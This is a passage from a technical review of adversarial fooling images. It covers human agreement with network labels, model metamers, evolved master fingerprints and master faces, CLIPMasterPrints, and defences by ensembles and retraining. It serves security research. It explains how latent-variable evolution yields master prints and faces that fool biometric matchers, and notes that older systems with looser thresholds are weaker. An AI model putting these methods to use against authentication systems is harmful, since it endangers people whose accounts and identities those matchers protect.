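Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average agreement for each task. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, we can also work out how strongly people favoured the machine's answer over the average alternative:

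r = p(n − 1) / (1 − p),

where p is the average agreement and n is the number of options. Pure guessing gives r = 1.

| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, machine's label or a random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 2.9 |
| CPPN, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 1.6 |
| CPPN, guess from 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 5.3 |
| CPPN, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 5.2 |
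| Static, choose one of eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 2.9 |

People agreed with the machine's labels more often than expected by chance in every task, including the one with static. When they guessed from 48 labels, the machine's label was among their five most frequent answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance.

However, a forced choice between two labels is a much weaker test than AlexNet's choice among 1,000. If people favour the network's label over each alternative by 2.9 to 1, they choose it 74% of the time when there are two options, but only 0.3% of the time when there are 1,000. A network that gives one of 1,000 classes a score of 99% favours it over the average alternative by about 99,000 to 1. The share of people who choose a label isn't the same as a network's confidence, but the gap between 2.9 and 99,000 is very large. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people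 truly recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the target class without some idea of the options.

### How images and foils change the result

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was 88% and 90% in the two tasks with 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues object that this measure doesn't show how small the agreement was. About 45% of blindfolded participants would also agree with the machine more often than chance, and none of the 335 people in these two tasks chose the machine's label for half or more of the images. For at least three quarters of the images, the most common answer wasn't the machine's label.

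Agreement also varied greatly between images. The image that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one. Others had a few features of the labelled object, such as the repeated rectangles in the "computer keyboard" image. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

To test whether people were guessing from such features, Dujmović and colleagues chose ten of the CPPN images and gave people four labels to choose from for each. When the other three labels were random, agreement with the network was 49.8%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers then picked alternatives that shared visible features with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, just above chance. People seem to be able to use the visible features to rule out some labels, but not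 to identify which of the remaining ones the network chose.

The choice of image mattered even more. The 2015 study had produced five CPPN images for each of these ten classes, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. New participants then labelled either the best or the worst images, with random labels as the alternatives. Their agreement with the networks was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the networks were equally confident about both. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), an earlier paper in the dispute, also concluded that agreement could range from well below to well above chance.

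In the published peer review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, one reviewer, evidently Firestone, defended a modest version of the claim he had made with Zhou. He said they had only set out to show that Nguyen and colleagues' description of their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" was too strong. According to the review, Nguyen has since agreed that the phrase may have been an overstatement. The reviewer also objected that Dujmović and colleagues had picked the foil labels by eye for their good fit, so it was unsurprising that other people found them tempting too.

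The modest claim still holds, because people agreed with the network more often than chance, on average, in every original task. But the results don't show that people and the network recognise the same things in the images. People can often use clues in the CPPN images, such as colours and repeated shapes, to rule out a random label, but these clues are rarely enough to identify the one the network chose.

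### Static and CPPN images shown to the same people

We can't tell from the original experiments which encoding transfers better to people. The ratio r for static is the same as for CPPN images with one random foil, but well below the ratio for CPPN images with 48 labels. The static task also probably helped people by giving them photographs to compare the static with and by using each label only once, which let them rule out images they had already used. Zhou and Firestone attribute the rise in accuracy over the eight trials to practice, but ruling out images could explain part of it.

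Dujmović and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which 198 people labelled images from both encodings in the same way. There were four sets of ten images, one for each combination of encoding and dataset (ImageNet or MNIST), and people chose from ten labels. Agreement was significantly higher for CPPN images than for static. It averaged 26% on ImageNet. On MNIST it was close to the chance rate of 10%, and people did slightly better than chance on the CPPN images but not on the static.

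This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing both encodings on the same unseen evaluator, and the result favours CPPNs. On ImageNet, however, the two sets may not have been equally good fooling images. The CPPN images all had source scores above 99%. The researchers drew the static at random from the 2015 images and don't report its scores. Most static from that study had fooled AlexNet poorly. The CPPN images also came from the set of 48 that had already produced above-chance agreement.

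The MNIST comparison is less open to this objection, because LeNet's confidence was typically 99.99% for both encodings. But the difference in people's scores was small. If those scores varied about as much as random guesses would, the reported effect size implies roughly 14% agreement on the CPPN images. With only ten images in each set, a few easy ones could produce that difference, and testing more people wouldn't make the images more representative.

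In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own static for ImageNet classes by following the gradient from random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. People saw three of these images with photographs of the target class and picked the one that matched. They did no better than chance, and no image had significant agreement. This contrasts with the 29% for the eight evolved static images. Since the program stopped as soon as the network was confident, it may have kept most of the original noise and added only a pattern too faint to see. Zhou and Firestone did notice a small "object" in some of the evolved static, often near the centre.

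The reviewers asked how well ResNet-18 recognised the static made for AlexNet, which would have directly tested whether noise transfers. The published article doesn't report such a test, so we can't tell whether the static was specific to AlexNet or whether other networks could detect a pattern in it that people couldn't see.

### Images selected to fool several networks

Dujmović and colleagues tested people on the 20 evolved images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Overall, people agreed with the networks about as much as they had on CPPN images that nobody had selected for transfer. If images fool many networks because they contain features the networks share, we might have expected people to respond to them more strongly. With random foils, people again chose the networks' label more often than chance. In a harder version, the researchers chose foils based on what 20 other people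 said the images looked like, and agreement fell below chance.

People agreed with each other more than with the networks. They therefore saw something consistent in the images, but it usually wasn't what the networks responded to. Many networks can evidently share features that people don't, so the human results are only a rough guide to how well an image will transfer to another network.

Photographs altered to fool several networks have had a small effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used gradients to change photographs so that ten ImageNet models would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They gave each model an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Two networks that they hadn't used to make the changes gave the altered photographs the intended label 57–89% of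 the time.

The researchers showed the photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. In the most informative condition, neither answer was correct. A person might see an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the intended answer significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. If the change had merely made the picture harder to see, they would have chosen each answer equally often. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

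The altered photographs also caused more mistakes when the correct answer was available. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which preserves its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. In 61 of 91 comparisons, each covering one person and one pair of classes, people were less accurate with the aligned change than with the flipped one. But the effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues put the drop in accuracy from unaltered photographs at less than 10%, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtler changes influence people.

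Elsayed and colleagues kept only photographs that fooled all ten models, or at least seven when neither answer was correct. They suspect that using several models was important, but they did not test whether these photographs affect people more than ones made on a single model. The results show that some changes affect both networks and people. They do not show that selecting for transfer between networks increases the effect on people.

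### Model metamers and private features

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked more directly at what is private to one network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural photograph at some stage of a network, even though the two pictures may look completely different. To make one, a program starts from white noise and follows the gradient to reduce the distance

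‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖,

where x is the new image, x₀ is the photograph and f lists the network's activations at the chosen stage. Later stages receive all their information from this one, so they respond to both pictures alike, and the network gives them the same label.

A metamer for one network can fail on another because the two may keep different information about an image. Suppose network A keeps only the sum of two measurements, while network B keeps only the first. A photograph with measurements 4 and 2 and an image with measurements 1 and 5 both sum to 6, so the image is a metamer of the photograph for A. It is not a metamer for B, which keeps 4 for the photograph and 1 for the image.

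Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten standard image-recognition networks and asked about 20 people per experiment to sort them into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages, which resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Even these low scores may overstate how recognisable the images were, because people choosing among 16 categories can score above chance on severely distorted pictures.

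Other networks also generally failed to recognise the class of late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages of the visual models, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. The metamers ranged from near copies of photographs to apparent noise, so both people and networks could score well simply when more of the photograph remained. This may explain why the result differs from that for the 20 widely transferring images, on which people agreed with the networks no more than usual.

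A late-stage metamer is close to being a fooling image, since its source network labels it as, say, a dog, while people see noise. The program can also change each pixel freely, like a search with a direct encoding. The poor transfer of these metamers supports the idea that images made this way often produce the intended response in one network without preserving the features that other networks use. When Feather and colleagues made the program favour smooth images and keep pixel values within the normal range, people recognised AlexNet's metamers more often, though still much less often than photographs. This is consistent with structured images transferring better, at least to human observers.

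Adversarial training also made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that this training removes some of the blind spots specific to that network. Transfer therefore depends on the source network's training as well as on how the image is encoded.

A metamer has to reproduce a network's response to one photograph, whereas evolution can push the class score of static far above that of a typical photograph. An evolved image could therefore score much lower on another network and still get the same label.

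## Images evolved through a generative model and tested on unseen matchers

A trained image generator is a stronger indirect encoding than a CPPN, which produces symmetry and repetition but has learned nothing from real pictures. The generator is a neural network trained on many examples, such as photographs of faces, to turn a short list of numbers into a new picture of the same kind. If evolution searches these numbers instead of the pixels, most candidates look roughly like real faces or fingerprints. Researchers have tested some of the resulting images on systems that the search never queried, so we can see whether natural-looking structure is enough to make an image transfer.

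### Latent variable evolution

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, named this method latent variable evolution, after the generator's inputs, which engineers call latent variables. They were looking for master prints, single fingerprint images that a matcher accepts as belonging to many different people. A matcher compares two prints and accepts them as the same finger if they are similar enough. If G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the input z, the fitness of z is the number of people whom the image matches:

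fitness(z) = m₁(G(z)) + m₂(G(z)) + … + m_N(G(z)).

Here N is the number of people in the training set, and mᵢ is 1 if the matcher accepts the image as person i and 0 if it doesn't. The evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting images and moves the distribution towards the inputs whose images scored best. It also learns which inputs work well together. The generator and the matcher stay fixed.

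The genome is very short. It consists of 100 numbers for the fingerprint generator and 512 for StyleGAN, the face generator in the later studies, which turns them into a picture with about 3.1 million colour values. The generator makes realistic pictures more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In some of the evolved fingerprints, the average input lay more than three standard deviations outside the distribution used in training, and the ridges were distorted.

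A fooling image for "starfish" has to get one chosen label out of 1,000, while a master print can match anyone, and the people it matches on an unseen matcher needn't be the ones it matched during the search. The chance rate also differs, because for a master print it depends on the matcher's false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. Testing one master print against thousands of people measures that print precisely, but doesn't show how well other prints from the same method would do.

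### Master fingerprints on two other matchers

Bontrager and colleagues targeted the small sensors in smartphones, which read only part of a finger. Systems with these sensors store several partial prints and accept a new print that matches any of them. The researchers used a database of 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, with half of the people used for the search and the other half for testing.

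The search used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher. The researchers then tested the prints on Bozorth3, an older open-source matcher, and Innovatrics, another commercial one. They used two generators, one trained on inked fingerprints and one on prints from a phone-type sensor. The table shows the share of the 360 test people whom a single image matched. The last column estimates that share for an ordinary print, which is compared 12 times with each person. If the false match rate is q and the comparisons are independent, the share is 1 − (1 − q)¹².

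| Matcher | False match rate | Inked-print generator | Sensor-print generator | Ordinary print (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger (searched) | 0.01% | 0.28% | 1.11% | 0.1% |
| VeriFinger (searched) | 0.1% | 8.61% | 22.50% | 1.2% |
| VeriFinger (searched) | 1% | 78.06% | 76.67% | 11.4% |
| Bozorth3 (unseen) | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| Bozorth3 (unseen) | 0.1% | 23.06% | 2.78% | 1.2% |
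| Bozorth3 (unseen) | 1% | 89.72% | 31.39% | 11.4% |
| Innovatrics (unseen) | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.83% | 0.1% |
| Innovatrics (unseen) | 0.1% | 0.83% | 3.61% | 1.2% |
| Innovatrics (unseen) | 1% | 10.56% | 25.28% | 11.4% |

Bontrager and colleagues describe the prints as roughly 10 to 30 times as effective on the unseen matchers as an ordinary print. That figure seems to come from comparing the share of people matched with the false match rate for a single comparison. Compared with the estimate for an ordinary print over 12 comparisons, the sensor-type print did only two to three times better at the two looser settings. The advantage would be larger if a person's 12 prints tend to match or fail together. Some of the advantage may come from the generators rather than from evolution, because their random images already had about twice the false match rate of real prints.

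The inked-type print's success depended heavily on the unseen matcher. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it matched 23% of people on Bozorth3 but fewer than 1% on Innovatrics, which is about what we would expect from an ordinary print. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that Bozorth3's age may explain the high figure. They conclude that their method doesn't depend on the quirks of any one matcher, but they base this on two images, and only one of them did better than we would expect from an ordinary print on both unseen matchers.

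The rows for VeriFinger and the other matchers aren't fully comparable either. For VeriFinger, the researchers evolved a separate print for each security level. For the unseen matchers, they used the prints evolved at 0.01%, according to the text, although a table caption gives the level as 1%. They chose these prints because they had transferred best, which makes the results look somewhat better than those of a typical evolved print.

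The paper includes one comparison of encodings. An earlier method by Roy and colleagues changed a list of minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, without producing an image. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its best single list matched 6.6% of people on VeriFinger, compared with 22.5% for the generator's print. At 0.01%, the older method did slightly better, matching 1.88% compared with 1.11%. These scores come only from VeriFinger, so they don't show which encoding transfers better.

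### Master faces and the effect of shared training data

A face-recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts two faces as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, evolved faces on three such systems, Dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace. They used one photograph each of 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard dataset, and kept 1,711 of these people out of the search. They set the false match rate at about 0.1% for FaceNet and SphereFace and used the recommended threshold for Dlib. With their own version of the evolutionary algorithm, the best face matched 17–22% of the held-out people, depending on the system. A random search through the generator's inputs, with the same number of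 evaluations, found faces that matched 5–10%.

Nine faces evolved one after another matched 44–64% of the whole dataset, but in this experiment Shmelkin and colleagues searched and tested on the same people. Throughout the study, they tested each face only on the system it had evolved against, so they did not measure transfer between systems.

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020) tested evolved faces on other systems in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*. (Huy Nguyen, who led this work, is not the Anh Nguyen who led the 2015 study of fooling images.) They evolved two faces on the same network, using a different face database for each. One also fooled DR-GAN, a system with a different architecture whose training data included the same photographs. The other fooled only the source network, and the researchers suggest the search may have overfitted to it.

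A larger study, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021), followed. The table shows the share of enrolled faces in the LFW evaluation set that each of three evolved faces matched on five systems. Each column names the system that guided the search. The training sets are CASIA-WebFace and the much larger MS-Celeb, and DR-GAN also used a third dataset.

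| System tested | Ordinary impostors | Evolved on Inception-ResNet (CASIA) | Evolved on DR-GAN (CASIA) | Evolved on Inception-ResNet (MS-Celeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet (CASIA) | 3.3% | 34.7% | 19.7% | 0.4% |
| DR-GAN (CASIA) | 3.7% | 8.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Inception-ResNet (MS-Celeb) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| FaceNet (MS-Celeb) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| ArcFace (MS-Celeb) | 12.3% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 2.5% |

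Shared training data seems to matter more here than shared architecture. The face evolved on the CASIA version of Inception-ResNet matched 8.1% of people on DR-GAN, which was also trained on CASIA, but only 0.8% on the MS-Celeb version of Inception-ResNet. The face evolved on the MS-Celeb version did worse on the CASIA version than an ordinary impostor. But shared data didn't guarantee transfer. The face evolved on the MS-Celeb version matched only 2.5% of people on ArcFace, which was also trained on MS-Celeb and wrongly accepted 12.3% of ordinary impostors.

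The full set of results supports this pattern less strongly. Huy Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the evolved face matches more often than ordinary impostors do. In their summary, faces evolved on one system succeeded against other systems in 9 of 48 tests when the systems shared only training data, 1 of 24 when they shared only an architecture and 3 of 72 when they shared neither. But these totals don't fit the detailed results, which cover 125 tests, including those on the source systems, while the summary covers 180. Counting from the detailed results gives 9 of 35, 3 of 15 and 11 of 50, respectively, and these success rates are much closer together.

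Some of these successes are also very small, such as 0.8% against 0.3%. Ordinary faces vary around the average too, so some would count as successes by the same rule. The larger effects in the table are better evidence of transfer than the number of successes.

Huy Nguyen and colleagues attribute master faces to clustering. If a system places many people's embeddings close together, a face in the middle of the cluster will match many of them. Where the clusters form depends partly on the training data. Searches on the MS-Celeb version of Inception-ResNet produced boys' faces, while those on the CASIA version and on DR-GAN produced mostly older men's. The training sets contained few children and few old people, so the systems may have learned less well to tell people in these groups apart. This would explain why a master face can transfer between systems with the same gaps in their training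 data.

### The dispute over newer face-recognition systems

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* that master faces hardly transfer. They tested the published images from both groups on six newer systems, including ArcFace and MagFace. They used three datasets with 13,000 to 26,000 images each, including all of LFW.

At a false match rate of 0.1%, the evolved faces matched an average of 0.01–0.31% of the people in a dataset, compared with the 17–22% that Shmelkin and colleagues had reported. At a false match rate of 10%, they matched 3–9% of the images, fewer than the 10% expected from ordinary impostors. Their similarity scores were also distributed much like those of ordinary impostors.

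The faces did no better on LFW, although both groups had used large parts of it in their searches. If the faces had failed only because the people were new, they should have done better there. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the change of system.

Some of the numbers can't be right as printed. On one dataset, the share of people matched by Shmelkin and colleagues' faces rises when the false match rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but a stricter threshold can't produce more matches. The highest value, 0.31%, is one of the suspect numbers. But the error would have to be very large for the true rate to be near 17%.

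A bigger difficulty is that the six systems were newer as well as unseen. Terhörst and colleagues didn't evolve new faces on them, so the low rates could partly reflect greater resistance to master faces of any kind. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), which extends the work by Shmelkin and colleagues, did evolve faces on more recent systems, but this tests how vulnerable those systems are, not whether the faces transfer. Terhörst and colleagues also don't report checking that the images copied from the papers still worked on the systems they were evolved on.

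The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huy Nguyen and colleagues found the clearest transfer between older systems with overlapping training data, at false match rates of a few per cent. Terhörst and colleagues emphasise rates of 0.1% and below, which the European border agency Frontex recommends. A face that is useless against a new system with a strict threshold could still help an attacker against an older system with a looser one.

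### The argument from the capacity of face representations

Terhörst and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect master faces to become less effective. Suppose every embedding is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and two faces match if their points are at most a distance r apart. If a system separates people perfectly, any two people are more than r apart. The capacity N is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere under this rule. The maximum coverage C is the largest number of them who can lie within r of a single master face. The greatest share of the capacity that one face can match is

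η = C / N.

On a circle, a master face placed between two neighbours matches only those two. If 16 people fit around the circle, it matches 12.5% of them, which is the share Terhörst and colleagues give for r = 0.4 in two dimensions. The share falls to 7.5% in three. Terhörst and colleagues calculated the capacity N (how many people fit) and the coverage C (how many of them one face can match) for 3 to 10 dimensions, then fitted curves to extrapolate further. Capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while coverage grows only as the cube of that number. For 128 dimensions and r = 1.18, their threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%, the fitted formulas give a capacity of about 10²⁶ people, of whom one face could match about 70,000, a share of practically zero.

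Terhörst and colleagues recommend using the extrapolation only as a rough guide to size. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't rule out effective master faces in a real database, because the formula divides by the number of people who could fit on the sphere, not by the number enrolled. LFW has fewer than 6,000 people, so all of them could in principle lie within reach of one master face and still be perfectly separated from one another. The argument works only if people are also spread widely over the sphere, which training may encourage.

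The argument is also about whether a system has effective master faces, not whether two systems share them. Two systems could both be crowded, but in different places and with different people, and a master face for one would then be an ordinary face for the other.

### CLIPMasterPrints

CLIP, the model that places images and captions in the same space, scores how well a picture fits a caption. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that score highly for many captions at once. They made them in three ways:

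- Pixels: the program starts from random pixels and follows the gradient.
- Generator: CMA-ES searches the inputs of an image decoder, the part of the picture generator Stable Diffusion that turns a compressed code into pixels.
- Photograph: the program follows the gradient from an existing picture but changes each pixel value by at most 15 levels out of 255.

In each case, an image's fitness is its lowest score over all the target captions, so it must fit every caption to score well. For the ImageNet tests, the generator search had 3,136 input numbers, far more than the face and fingerprint searches, and it produced grainy, high-contrast patterns rather than recognisable pictures. A decoder trained on natural pictures can evidently still produce unnatural ones when evolution chooses the inputs freely.

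Freiberger and colleagues made one image by each method for 25 ImageNet classes and calculated how many real photographs of those classes each image outscored. They then moved the model's image and caption embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. This reduces the modality gap, a separation between the two kinds of embedding that keeps even well-matched pairs from scoring highly.

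| Photographs outscored | Pixels | Generator | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Same image on the altered model | 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| New image made on the altered model | 63.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% |
| That new image on the original model | 76.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |

This is the closest the paper comes to a transfer test. The image evolved through the generator and the pixel image both failed on the altered model. The new images, made for the altered model, worked slightly better on the original. Images made for the harder version therefore worked on the easier one but not the reverse, much as in the test of sparse images on CIFAR-10.

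However, the two versions have the same weights and process pixels in the same way, so they differ only in how they compare pictures with captions. The result shows that all three original images depended on the modality gap, but it doesn't show whether a separately trained model would respond to them. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled three other models, including the newer BLIP and SigLIP, but they made new images for each model by altering photographs. This shows that other models have the same weakness, but not that one image can exploit it in several of them.

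One result does favour the generator. When the researchers blurred parts of the images, the evolved image seemed to lose less of its score than the other two. An image that depends less on exact details might transfer better, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Realistic structure and private responses

The face experiments show that a realistic image can work on the system it was evolved on but transfer poorly to others. The face evolved on the MS-Celeb version of Inception-ResNet matched 27 times as many people on that system as an ordinary impostor did, but it did worse than an ordinary impostor on three of the four other systems. For evolved CPPN images, 17–21% of labels were the same on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, even though CPPNs use nothing from real pictures. The two rates measure different things, but more realistic images don't seem to transfer more reliably.

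This makes sense because a face matcher normally compares only faces, so looking like a face doesn't make a picture match anyone in particular. The match depends on finer differences, which two systems can learn to weigh differently. In the model with two linear scorers, the generator discards many patterns that no face contains, but many of the patterns it keeps can still affect only one system's score. Realistic structure could help transfer more directly for an object classifier. An image evolved for "starfish" through a good generator of natural pictures might contain a starfish, and other networks would then probably agree on the label. But people would recognise the starfish too, so the picture would no longer be a fooling image.

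None of these studies tested evolved pixel noise on the same unseen matchers, so they can't show how much the generator helped. Bontrager and colleagues gave the fingerprint matchers images of random noise, and the matchers found no minutiae in them. Evolved noise might do better, but a system that first checks for a fingerprint or a face could reject it before making any comparison. An image may need realistic structure to pass that check, even though the structure doesn't make it match.

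## Ensembles, retrained networks and reward models as targets

Evolved images often fail to fool networks that the search never queried. One possible defence is therefore to combine the scores of several networks into an ensemble, since an image that exploits one member may not fool the rest. Another is to retrain a network on the images that fooled it. Researchers have tried both with image classifiers, and have also built ensembles of reward models, which score the responses of language models.

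### Three networks in one search

Nguyen and colleagues combined AlexNet and GoogLeNet with CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet with similar performance, and used the mean of the three confidences as an image's fitness. After 4,000 generations, the mean was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. They don't name the encoding, but the length of the run suggests CPPNs.

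A high mean leaves little room for a dissenting member. If n networks have a mean confidence of m, the lowest of the n scores is at least

1 − n(1 − m),

because the other scores can't exceed 100%. With three networks and a mean of 90%, every network gives the class at least 70%. That is more than half, so the class is the top label on all three. In a larger ensemble the same mean guarantees less. With ten networks, nine could give 100% and the tenth nothing.

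The median of 65.2% doesn't show that the images fooled GoogLeNet. CaffeNet and AlexNet are near-copies, and if both gave 97.8%, the mean across the three networks would be 65.2% even if GoogLeNet gave 0%. At least half of the images could have reached their scores this way, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report the scores from each network. The ensemble seems to have made fooling harder, since the CPPN search on AlexNet alone reached a median of 88.11%, although that search ran for 1,000 more generations.

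All three networks guided the search, so the 231 images show that one picture can fool several networks at once. They don't show transfer, which would require testing the images on a fourth network.

The model with linear scorers from the discussion of theories gives a reason to expect some transfer. When n scorers guide the search, the best image for their mean score contains the shared component s and the average of the private components. That average has a squared length of only |p|²/n, because the private components are perpendicular to each other. On an unseen scorer, the image therefore keeps the fraction

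|s|² / (|s|² + |p|²/n)

of its gain on the ensemble. The table uses the same invented squared lengths as before: 9 for the shared component with both encodings, and for the private component 1 with restricted patterns and 81 with free pixels.

| Scorers in the search | Restricted patterns, fraction kept | Free pixels, fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% |
| Three, two of them identical | 94% | 17% |
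| Three different | 96% | 25% |
| Ten different | 99% | 53% |

In this model, adding near-copies of a network to an ensemble helps little. Evolving images on an ensemble also helps free-pixel images more than images built from restricted patterns, so it would narrow the gap between the encodings. No published study seems to have tested this by evolving both kinds of image on an ensemble and trying them on a network outside it.

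### Altered photographs made on four networks and tested on a fifth

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, did hold out a network for testing. They took 100 photographs that five ImageNet networks all labelled correctly, chose an unrelated target label for each, and followed the gradient to make the networks give that label. In the ensemble version, they increased the mean confidence of four networks, the same kind of score as in 2015. The table shows how often a held-out network gave the target label.

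| Unseen network | Made on one other network | Made on the four other networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The improvement clearly came from the ensemble. The program changed the photographs more in the ensemble version (by about 30 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 23), but larger changes made on a single network didn't help, and random noise never produced the target label.

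Transfer was best to the three ResNets, each of which had two relatives in the ensemble, and worst to GoogLeNet, which had none. This fits the idea that images made on an ensemble exploit features its members share, and fool other networks only to the extent that those networks resemble its members. But having a relative wasn't enough on its own, because images made on one ResNet hardly ever transferred to another.

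Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, and judged the resulting labels themselves. They considered the label close to the target for 18% of the images made on the ensemble, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

These images still showed the original object, which competes with the target label. But the 2023 study of unrecognisable images, which show no such object, also found much higher transfer with three source networks than with one. An ensemble can therefore be a disadvantage to its owner because, although it makes the search harder, an image that fools all its members is also more likely to fool a network outside it.

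### Retraining on CPPN images

Whether the old images still fool a retrained network is a separate question from whether a new search guided by that network can find images that do. A defence can succeed against the old images and fail completely against a new search.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding an extra class for fooling images. They evolved CPPN images to fool a network, put a sample of them into the new class, trained the next network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again. Half of the sample came from the last generation of each run and half from the first, so the class also contained simple patterns that evolution hadn't yet improved.

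*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports 14 rounds of retraining on MNIST. It gives each network's error rate with and without the CPPN images in the validation set, and we can use the difference to calculate how many of these images the network missed. The table shows the first and last rounds and the two after which the new search for fooling images did worst.

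| Retraining | Held-out CPPN images recognised as fooling images | Median confidence in newly evolved images |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 975 of 1,000 | 97.42% |
| 3rd | 1,183 of 1,200 | 72.52% |
| 6th | 1,499 of 1,500 | 76.13% |
| 14th | 2,298 of 2,300 | 99.15% |

The final network recognised nearly every CPPN image from the earlier searches, but evolution still found new ones that it labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. By then, about a quarter of its training images were fooling images. The held-out images probably included close relatives of the training images, which made them easier to recognise than images from a new search.

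On ImageNet, by contrast, retraining made the network harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network with 9,000 CPPN images added as a new class, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class. It was as accurate on photographs as the first, and a comparison of its error rates implies that it recognised at least 96% of the 2,000 held-out CPPN images. When they ran a new search for images to fool it, the median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1% for the first network. Retraining hadn't prevented fooling without the extra images in the new class.

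The researchers then showed the second network 70 recognisable CPPN images that people had bred on Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Its training data had included no CPPN images like these, so it must have learned something about how CPPN images generally look. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that ImageNet retraining worked better because CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

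This makes the new class partly a detector for the encoding. Nothing in its training would make it recognise static, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't run the directly encoded search on the retrained network. The 11.7% figure also comes from a search of the original length, and a longer search might have done better.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 using both encodings and SPOOF, their search that changes one pixel value at a time. They added a fooling class with 10,000 training images but retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The table gives the median confidence that new searches reached before and after retraining.

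| Network | CPPN | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The CPPN searches used 2,000 queries per class and the direct-encoding searches used 50,000, so we can compare results within each encoding but not between them. SPOOF's scores were unchanged after retraining, but it had 150,000 queries instead of the 50,000 it had before. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining slows this search without stopping it.

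The exception is the direct encoding on ResNet-50, where retraining lowered the median confidence to 2.60%. The search still succeeded for 35.40% of the classes, down from 96.44%. With CPPNs, the median confidence on ResNet-50 rose slightly after retraining.

Gupta and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possibility is that ResNet-50 represents all evolved static in a similar way, whatever class it was meant for. If so, the final layer could detect new static with a single weighted sum of the features. This can't be a general property of static, because retraining had no such effect on AlexNet or ViT-B/16. The result shows that resistance to one kind of evolved image needn't extend to another. Each network was apparently retrained only on images from the kind of search it was then tested against, so we don't know whether the ResNet-50 that resisted static would also resist CPPN images.

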